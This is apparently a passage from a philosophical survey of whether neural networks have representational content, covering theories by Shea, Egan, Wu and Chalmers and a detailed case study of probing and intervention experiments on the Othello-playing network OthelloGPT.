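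*Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* (Kieval, 2026) argues that generic networks, which are built with little theory about their subject, don't meet the conditions for representing it as scientific models do. On the more demanding accounts, scientists have to interpret a model's parts as standing for parts of the world, and the users of these networks usually don't. Less demanding accounts only require that people can use the model to draw conclusions about its subject, but Kieval thinks that applying this to generic networks risks making the requirement trivial. This argument concerns what a network represents *for scientists*. A state that no scientist has interpreted might still guide the network's later layers, so the argument doesn't settle what role the cat unit plays in the network.

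### How representing could begin

Yiling Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that existing theories can't explain how a physical system first comes to represent anything. The states Wu has in mind must be about something, the system must use them in a way that depends on what they are about, and they must be able to be wrong by a standard within the system itself. Wu isn't asking about correlations or the statistical patterns that training stores in a network.

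Wu examines five approaches and argues that each starts from a system that already has content or something like it. The language of thought hypothesis starts with mental symbols. Teleosemantics starts with natural selection, which Wu agrees doesn't presuppose representation. But selection gives a state content only if the rest of the organism uses that state in the right way, and Wu holds that this already makes the organism a user of content. If we explain that use by an earlier state that the organism used as a representation, we also have to explain how it came to use the earlier state that way.

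Wu accepts that every theory leaves something unexplained. Classical genetics could take genes for granted because it was explaining inheritance. But saying that the first replicator appeared because its genes replicated would assume what it was meant to explain.

Even if Wu is right, there may be a fact about what the cat unit represents. Wu doesn't claim that the five approaches are wrong about what existing representations mean, that the origin of representation is inexplicable, or that every possible theory has the same fault. The paper also doesn't claim to prove that language models lack representations. It cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which models made mistakes when familiar word patterns no longer led to the right answer, but those mistakes are weak evidence about the much stronger models released since.

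The argument against teleosemantics is also open to doubt. Suppose that, by chance, light raises the level of some chemical in a single-celled creature, and the chemical slows the creature's movements. The creature therefore stays in the light, where it feeds better, and its descendants inherit the link. We have described only causes and reproduction, but the chemical now has a function that Millikan could use to give it a content. Wu would answer that we still haven't explained why the chemical *represents* light. That is a fair challenge to Millikan's theory, but it doesn't show that we assumed a creature that already represented something.

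The question is easier to study in networks than in animals. Training often starts from random weights, and researchers can save copies of the network as it trains. They could find out when a unit first distinguishes cats from other inputs and when later layers first use that distinction. They would still need a theory of representation to decide when the unit begins to represent cats.

### What contents explain

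The main argument that contents are real is that they explain why a system succeeds and fails. Martínez (2025) writes in *Mental Representation* that cognitive scientists postulate representations to explain how people, animals and artificial systems perform tasks. Shea holds that such explanations apply to deep networks as well as brains.

In one experiment, researchers swapped "France" for "China" inside a language model. If the original state represents France, we can use facts about France to predict the model's answers about the currency and the national anthem. We can also predict its errors when the state for China is active instead. We couldn't make these predictions from a description that leaves out content and says only that French topics cause the state and that it leads to the answers "Paris", "French" and "Europe". The predictions aren't certain, since the researchers found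 the expected new answer in only some trials, but they cover questions that nobody used to identify the state.

John Krakauer and William Ramsey think that researchers exaggerate this benefit. Sprevak and Fallon report their argument that describing a state as a "causal mediator", which simply links inputs to outputs, could explain and predict equally well. Before anyone attributes a neural representation, Krakauer and Ramsey want stronger evidence, such as evidence about how higher-level processes use the state. Like Ramsey's comparison with a firing pin, their objection works well against the cat unit. For the state in the language model, the mediator description can match the predictions only if it is something like "it leads to whatever answer is true of France". That description relates the state to France and to truth, so it includes much of what a defender of content wanted.

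The model learned from text about France, the state correlates with France, and the later layers learned to produce the matching facts. Shea thinks a correlation that explains success in this way gives the state its content. Egan could accept all of this except Shea's conclusion, and call the content a gloss that the correlation makes useful. They could agree about every experiment on the model and still disagree about this, so another successful intervention would not settle the matter.

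In *Representationalism and Rationality*, Miłkowski argues that error is evidence for realism about content. He thinks misrepresentation is needed to explain both how agents learn from their mistakes and why some of their actions fail. He concludes that such agents have representations whose vehicles have effects because of their contents. This argument is stronger for a system that corrects itself than for a classifier with fixed weights.

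### Attitudes that don't require a mind

People usually think of beliefs and desires as states of a mind, so saying that a network believes something seems to imply that it has a mind. Chalmers tries to avoid this implication with generalised propositional attitudes, which even a thermostat can have. These include the "models", "goals" and "probabilities" that engineers already talk about, as well as kinds of attitude that have no everyday name. Chalmers expects researchers to refine these categories as they learn which ones help to explain AI systems.

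His long-term aim is thought logging, a running record of a system's attitudes. In his simple example of a chess program, the log shows a goal of winning, a judgement with a probability of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, a goal of making that move, and finally the move. A complete log may be impossible, because a system that believes it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or Paris is in Spain, along with endlessly many other disjunctions. The log could instead include only active attitudes, or the most important ones, or answer particular queries. A fuller version would also record the system's reasons for each attitude and the mechanism responsible for it.

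Present methods are a long way from this. A standard probe needs separate training for each proposition, so it can't detect a thought that nobody anticipated. Chalmers thinks the project will take decades, and he bases his hope partly on future theories of content. Nobody has a complete theory of which physical or computational facts give a system which attitudes. If we had one, we could in principle apply it to a network whose workings we know in detail, but even full knowledge of a program doesn't always let us work out what it will do.

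Generalised attitudes answer the objection that networks don't have minds, but Brandom objected that the parrot doesn't use what it says in reasoning. Calling the thermostat's reading a generalised attitude doesn't give it a role in reasoning, so to that extent Chalmers has changed the question. The change may be sensible, since we may be able to tell whether a system is aiming at an earthquake without settling whether its aim counts as a desire in Brandom's or Davidson's sense.

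If the log records more than a thermostat's would, however, researchers again need evidence of inference. In the chess example, the program adopts the goal of moving its queen *because* it judges that the move will win. Researchers would have to show that changing the judgement changes the goal, and that the program could use the same judgement for something else. They would also still have to choose between rival interpretations. A log for the cat flap has to specify whether the network assigns a probability of 0.8 or 0.5 to a cat being there, and calling the attitude "generalised" doesn't help researchers choose.

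### What researchers mean by "represents"

Favela and Machery (2023) tested how researchers apply the word "representation". They gave 736 psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers short descriptions of how a brain responds to things, and asked about six ways of describing the response. Three referred to content ("represents", "is about", "identifies"), two to causes ("responds to", "processes"), and one to information ("carries information"). Participants were generally unsure whether the brain activity was a representation and preferred the causal descriptions, with little difference between disciplines.

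Favela and Machery took this as evidence that the concept itself is unclear, and suggested reforming it or giving it up. Some of the uncertainty could instead arise because a short description may not say how the rest of the brain uses the activity. On many theories, nobody can judge whether something is a representation without knowing that, so "unsure" would be the right answer even from someone with a perfectly clear concept. Favela and Machery (2024), in *Precis of “Investigating the Concept of Representation in the Neural and Psychological Sciences”*, also consider keeping the concept as it is. Biologists in different fields share the concept of a gene partly because it is imprecise, and "representation" may be useful for the same reason.

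Baker and colleagues compared how people use the word "representation" in philosophy, neuroscience, cognitive science and computer science. They sort the uses into three levels, depending on whether a state carries information, carries it in a form the system could use, or affects what the system does. Suppose a brain area responds both to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces. On the first level, the area represents faces or face-like objects, so its response to an outlet isn't a mistake. On the second, a researcher who assumes that the area's task is to identify other people can call that response a misrepresentation. On the third, the researcher would also want evidence that the response affects what the person sees or does. Baker and colleagues don't think any level is more correct than the others, and they doubt that even they could all agree on a single definition.

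*Mental, Scientific, and Artificial Representations* (2026), by Nina Poth and Annika Schuster, compares the concepts of representation used in AI, cognitive science and the philosophy of science. According to Sprevak and Fallon, it concludes that the AI concept is fundamentally different from the other two in what it implies about content, misrepresentation and use. If so, a philosopher and an engineer can agree that "the network represents cats" but mean different things. In a discussion in The Transmitter (2025), the philosopher Rosa Cao said that researchers can keep using the word "representation" for things that have little to do with mental representation, as long as they don't switch between the two meanings and claim to have explained something when they haven't.

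### Wording an attribution

Suppose the cat unit is part of the network that controls the cat flap, and switching the unit off keeps the flap closed when a cat arrives. How a writer should report this depends on which view of content they accept.

| Whose view is right | What to write |
|---|---|
| Davidson or Dennett | "The system behaves as though it believes that a cat is at the flap and wants to let cats in." |
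| Egan | "To explain how the flap keeps dogs out, we describe the unit's firing as meaning *cat*." |
| Hutto and Myin | "The unit responds to cats, and its response opens the flap." |
| Kieval | "The network's intermediate activations help it to admit cats", without inferring that they represent cats |
| Shea | "The unit represents cats, because its correlation with cats explains how the flap admits the right animals." |
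| Chalmers | "The system represents that a cat is present, in a sense that doesn't require a mind." |

If Davidson or Dennett is right, the report should also give the goals it assumes and any rival interpretation that fits equally well. Wu's argument wouldn't change the report's description of the unit's present content, but it would be a reason not to claim that training explains how the network first came to represent anything. Someone who doesn't want to choose a view can report how often the unit fires for cats and for other animals, and what happens to the flap when the unit is switched off.

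## One network assessed from start to finish: the Othello model

Researchers have run most of these tests on OthelloGPT, a small network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. The question here is whether it represents that a black piece is on square e4.

In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A legal move traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A player with no legal move misses a turn.

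Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. (This is not the group that probed T5 for the contents of beakers.) The network received only a list of moves, such as "C5, C4", and had to predict the next one. Nobody gave it the rules, showed it a board or told it which squares are neighbours. On new games its first choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because another copy trained without any of the games that open with C5, a quarter of all possible games, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

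The square e4 is unusual because it is one of the four centre squares, which already hold discs when the game starts. Nobody plays there, so the input has no token for e4, and the network can determine the colour of the disc there only by computing which moves have flipped it. In Li and colleagues' notation, e4 and d5 start white, and d4 and e5 start black. If Black opens with e3, the white disc on e4 is between black discs on e3 and e5, so it turns black.

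### Reading the board

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify every square as black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error rate in any layer.

| Network | Linear probe (%) | Probe with a hidden layer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on human championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on random games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

The linear probe does only slightly better on the trained networks than on the untrained one. The larger probe does much better, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the probe itself may be computing the board state, rather than the network. The same kind of probe fails on the untrained network, which partly answers this objection.

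Many squares are also easy to predict. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares the probes' accuracy with that of a prediction made without working out any flips, using only simple facts about the moves, such as who played on a square and how long ago. Only accuracy above that level is evidence that the network tracks flips. These facts help little with e4, because nobody plays there.

### Black and white, mine and yours

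Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe got 99.6% of squares right in the best layer, compared with about 75% with black and white labels. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports similar results, including 90.8% in the first layer.

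These averages cover all 64 squares, so the probe's accuracy on e4 could be much lower. If every error behind the 99.6% were on e4, the probe would be wrong about that square 0.4% × 64 = 25.6% of the time. That is very unlikely, but a claim about e4 should include the probe's accuracy on that square.

The new labels and the old ones describe different facts. After Black opens with e3, it is White's turn and the black disc on e4 is "yours". If White replies with f5, the disc on e5 turns white and the disc on e4 stays black. But it is then Black's turn, so the disc on e4 is now "mine".

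Algebra shows why a linear probe can succeed with one set of labels and fail with the other. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's.

| | Black's turn (t = 1) | White's turn (t = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Mine (m = 1) | black | white |
| Yours (m = −1) | white | black |

A linear probe that reads m and t computes a score w₁m + w₂t + b, which should be positive for black and negative for white. The scores for the two black cells add up to 2b, and so do the scores for the two white cells. If the probe got all four cells right, 2b would have to be both positive and negative, so it must get at least one wrong. A probe with a hidden layer can compute mt, which is 1 exactly when the disc is black. So the larger probe in the first experiments may itself have done some of the computation needed to recover colour.

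This counts against the original claim. A disc that belongs to the player to move is black about half the time, so the "mine" direction for e4 carries almost no information about colour on its own. An observer can recover the colour from the layer only by also recovering whose turn it is. The network doesn't need colour to predict legal moves, which depend only on which discs belong to the player to move. The state's correlation with ownership therefore explains the network's success, so on Shea's theory the state represents that the disc on e4 belongs to the player whose turn it is. Nanda and colleagues mention the danger of "projecting our preconceptions", since black and white seemed the obvious labels to people.

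Nanda and colleagues assigned "mine" and "yours" by whether the move number was odd or even, so perhaps the state tracks only whose turn it would *normally* be, rather than whose turn it is. These differ after a missed turn, which the input doesn't mark. *How High Is 0.6?* reports that the network still predicts a legal move 98.67% of the time after a missed turn, compared with 99.94% overall. If it relied only on counting moves, it would often predict moves for the wrong player. But this is evidence about the network's predictions, so someone would still have to check the state for e4 after missed turns.

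### Changing the board

To find out whether the network uses the state, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. Each step applied the rule x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x, where x is the activation vector, L is the probe's loss for the target board, and α sets the step size. Changing one layer wasn't enough, because later layers also drew on activations that still reflected the original board. They got the best results by changing five successive layers.

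After Black plays e3, White can play d3, f3 or f5. If the disc on e4 were white, White could play c4, d3, e2, e6 or f5. Changing only e4 from black to white should therefore rule out f3 and allow c4, e2 and e6. No real game could reach the changed board, because playing e3 turns e4 black.

If the changed board has N legal moves, Li and colleagues take the network's top N predictions and count the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. On 1,000 boards that a real game could reach, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the unedited predictions. On 1,000 boards that no game could reach, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59. Each illegal move in the top N takes the place of a legal one, so errors come in pairs. The top N predictions must therefore have been exactly the legal moves on at least 94% of the reachable boards and 97% of the unreachable ones.

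Nanda and colleagues got an average of 0.10 errors just by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations, and 0.02 when they added the "empty" direction to erase a disc. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes the interventions to confirm that the board state has a causal role. Makelov and colleagues' warning about dormant pathways applies less strongly here, because the directions came from probes trained to read the board rather than from a search for whatever changes the output most.

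Li and colleagues also measured how much changing each square lowered the probability of a predicted move. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly the ones that made the move legal. Many other squares also mattered in the network trained on championship games, as one would expect if it had learned some strategy.

### Many small rules

A person might keep track of an Othello board by looking along each line from the new disc and flipping whatever it traps. The network seems instead to use many independent rules, each for a small part of the board. Jennifer Lin and colleagues argue for this in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an online report from 2024, though they couldn't rule out that the network also uses a single general algorithm. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* describes such rules as conditions on one square,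 one direction and a number of discs to flip. For example, a rule for e4 might apply only when a new disc on e3 traps exactly one disc in the direction of e5. A commenter on Lin's report thought such a collection of rules might be close to the best a network of this design can do.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier work as finding that the network first updates the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. From about the thirtieth move on, however, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board, even when they required only the discs that made each move legal. As the board fills up, more of the empty squares become legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough to predict them. Changing the network's internal board still changed the predictions at this stage, with 0.112 errors on average,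 so the network seems to use both the board and a shortcut.

The state for e4 can have content even if the network computes it with local rules, because a state can be about a disc however it was computed. But local rules make it less likely that the network has one general rule for flipping discs.

### The same board by different routes

Two games can reach the same position through different moves. If the same player is to move, the same continuations are legal, so a network with one coherent picture of the game should treat the two alike. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes tests of this by Keyon Vafa and colleagues. The network trained on championship games failed. It would predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, it produced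 mostly invalid games. The network trained on random games did not have these problems.

Yet the probe with a hidden layer had an error rate of only 9.4% on the championship network, compared with 25.4% on the untrained one. So a probe can do much better on a trained network than on an untrained one even when the trained network has no coherent picture of the board. Championship players avoid most legal moves, and the championship training set was also far smaller, at about 112,000 games, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences was responsible.

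Cao and colleagues also found that linear probes on the random-game network could separate legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, failing to trap a disc, and making a move that only the opponent could make. They didn't test whether changing these states affects the predictions, leaving that to later work. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and found that all of them learned similar features of the board. This makes the result less likely to be specific to one design, but as Landau and Keren argued, agreement between networks doesn't establish what their states mean.

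### Structure, inference and belief

With 64 squares and three possible states for each, there are 192 combinations of square and state. Each activation vector has 512 numbers, so the network has room for a separate direction for each combination, like a separate unit for *red square*. If it uses separate directions, "mine" on e4 and "mine" on d3 may have nothing in common, and Evans would doubt that the network has a single ability to represent discs as belonging to a player. Cao and colleagues were also able to read the board with probes based on tensor products, which treat squares and owners as roles and fillers. To show that the network itself has this structure, someone would have to disable whatever the "mine" directions share and find that every square is affected.

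The best evidence of recombination is that the network predicts the right moves for boards that no game can reach, even though those arrangements of discs did not occur in its training games. Li and colleagues also found that the probe weights for neighbouring squares form a rough grid. This could make the state a map in Camp's sense, but only if later layers use the grid. However, a jumbled version of the grid also appears in the untrained network.

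The state for e4 also plays some part in inference. Changing it rules out one move and allows three others, and each of these effects depends on the surrounding discs. A firing pin has nothing like this range of effects. But all the conclusions are about which moves are legal. The probe never gives both "mine" and "yours" a high probability, but this doesn't show that the network treats them as incompatible, because the probe's three probabilities have to add up to 1 whatever the network does.

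The state does fairly well on Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for belief. It is accurate, the network uses it, one method reads every square, and it seems coherent in the random-game network. But every input is a game in progress, so the network never has to distinguish a board it takes to be real from one it merely supposes. Hofweber and colleagues would add that training rewarded correct predictions rather than true states.

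| Test | What the evidence shows | What it leaves open | Who could stop here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | A linear probe recovers who owns nearly every disc | The accuracy for e4 alone | Many machine-learning researchers, but few philosophers |
| Use | Changing one disc changes the predicted moves to match | How much the network relies on the board late in a game | Chalmers, who accepts that even a thermostat represents |
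| Content and error | Ownership explains success better than colour, and a false disc leads to illegal moves | Whether correcting the network's own mistakes about the board improves its moves | Shea and Millikan |
| Structure | The network handles arrangements that no game produces | Whether "mine" is one ability or 64 | Camp and perhaps Ramsey, if the board works as a map |
| Inference | The state for e4 affects several moves, depending on nearby discs | Conclusions about anything except legal moves | Anyone who requires only some appropriate inferences, which Brandom would think too few |
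| Belief | The state is accurate, coherent and used | Whether the network believes or merely supposes | Dennett, if calling it belief predicts the moves well, but not Davidson |

Hutto and Myin could accept every experimental result here and still deny that the network represents anything, and Egan could treat "the disc on e4 is mine" as a useful gloss.

### Using a board and learning a game

Even if the network represents who owns the disc on e4, it doesn't follow that the network could learn another game in the same way. Wu's *Map Users and Mapmakers* has a five-part table to prevent this kind of inference. The last column here applies that table to the network trained on random games.

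| Achievement | What it supports | What needs further evidence | The Othello network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking something across different presentations | Recognising it in similar variations | Learning new distinctions | Yes, for one board reached by different moves |
| Applying a structure | Inferences in the same domain, including untested ones | Discovering the structure | Yes, for predicting legal moves |
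| Acquiring a structure from a full description | Learning from other descriptions | Learning from examples | No evidence, and its 60 tokens can't state a rule |
| Acquiring a structure from observations | Learning similar structures from observations | Choosing which observations to make | Training did this, but these experiments don't test the finished network |
| Retaining what it acquired | Using it again after similar interruptions | Keeping more, or for longer | The weights last, but nothing carries over from one game to the next |

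Wu places the Othello results in the second row. Success in one row doesn't guarantee success in any other. For example, a system might adopt any rule that someone describes to it but be unable to work out the same rule from labelled examples. Another might learn perfectly from examples chosen for it but, when choosing its own, ask about the same uninformative case sixteen times.

Wu applies this to a claim by the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who wrote in 2023 that the Othello work supports the conclusion that "LLMs build world models". If the claim means that the network has a board state and uses it, the evidence supports it for Othello. The claim would need more evidence if it also meant that the finished network could work out the rules of a new game.

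In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) sort understanding into three grades. Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of one thing through a single feature. State-of-the-world understanding connects features into facts, which may be static, like where a bridge is, or dynamic, like the state of something that keeps changing. Principled understanding replaces a collection of memorised facts with a compact mechanism that links them.

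The network's representation of the board fits the dynamic kind of state-of-the-world understanding, since the network updates it after every move. Principled understanding is more doubtful if the network relies on a collection of local rules. A clearer example of principled understanding is a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the possible sums and found a procedure that works for the rest. Beckmann and Queloz expect a single model to contain both sophisticated mechanisms and crude shortcuts, as the Othello network does in the endgame.

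### Wording the verdict

The experiments support the claim that, in a network trained on random Othello games, a linear probe recovers whether each disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. They also support the claim that changing this internal state for one square usually changes the predicted moves to match, even on boards that no game could reach. Accepting these claims requires no theory of content. Someone who accepts Shea's theory can add that the network represents that the disc on e4 belongs to the player whose turn it is. The original claim, that the network represents that there is a black piece on e4, would need further evidence that the network works out the disc's colour by combining ownership with whose turn it is, and that it uses that colour.

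Nanda and colleagues describe their intervention as making the model "believe" in an altered board. This is convenient shorthand, but a reader could take it as a finding about belief. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, recommend describing AI systems by the specific capacities they have shown. For this network, that means saying it "predicts moves that are legal on the changed board" instead of saying it "understands Othello".

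### The cat unit

The cat unit in a plain classifier passes the discrimination test if it separates new photographs of cats from other photographs better than units in an untrained network do. Beckmann and Queloz would also ask whether it is sensitive, responding to cats in many different forms, and specific, responding most strongly only to cats. The small dogs at dusk are a problem for specificity. The unit passes the use test if switching it off lowers the "cat" score, though Ramsey would compare it to a firing pin.

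On Shea's theory, the unit's content is *cat*, and its responses to dogs are errors. Neander would say that it represents a cat-like appearance. The unit can mean "cat here", but it can't attribute a property to one of two cats. Its only effect is to raise one score, whatever else is in the picture, so it has no role in inference comparable to that of the state for e4, and there is nothing to test for belief. In Wu's table, the unit gets credit for tracking cats across different photographs. A careful writer would report that the unit responds to cats and that the classifier uses this response to label them. A follower of Shea could add that the unit represents cats.
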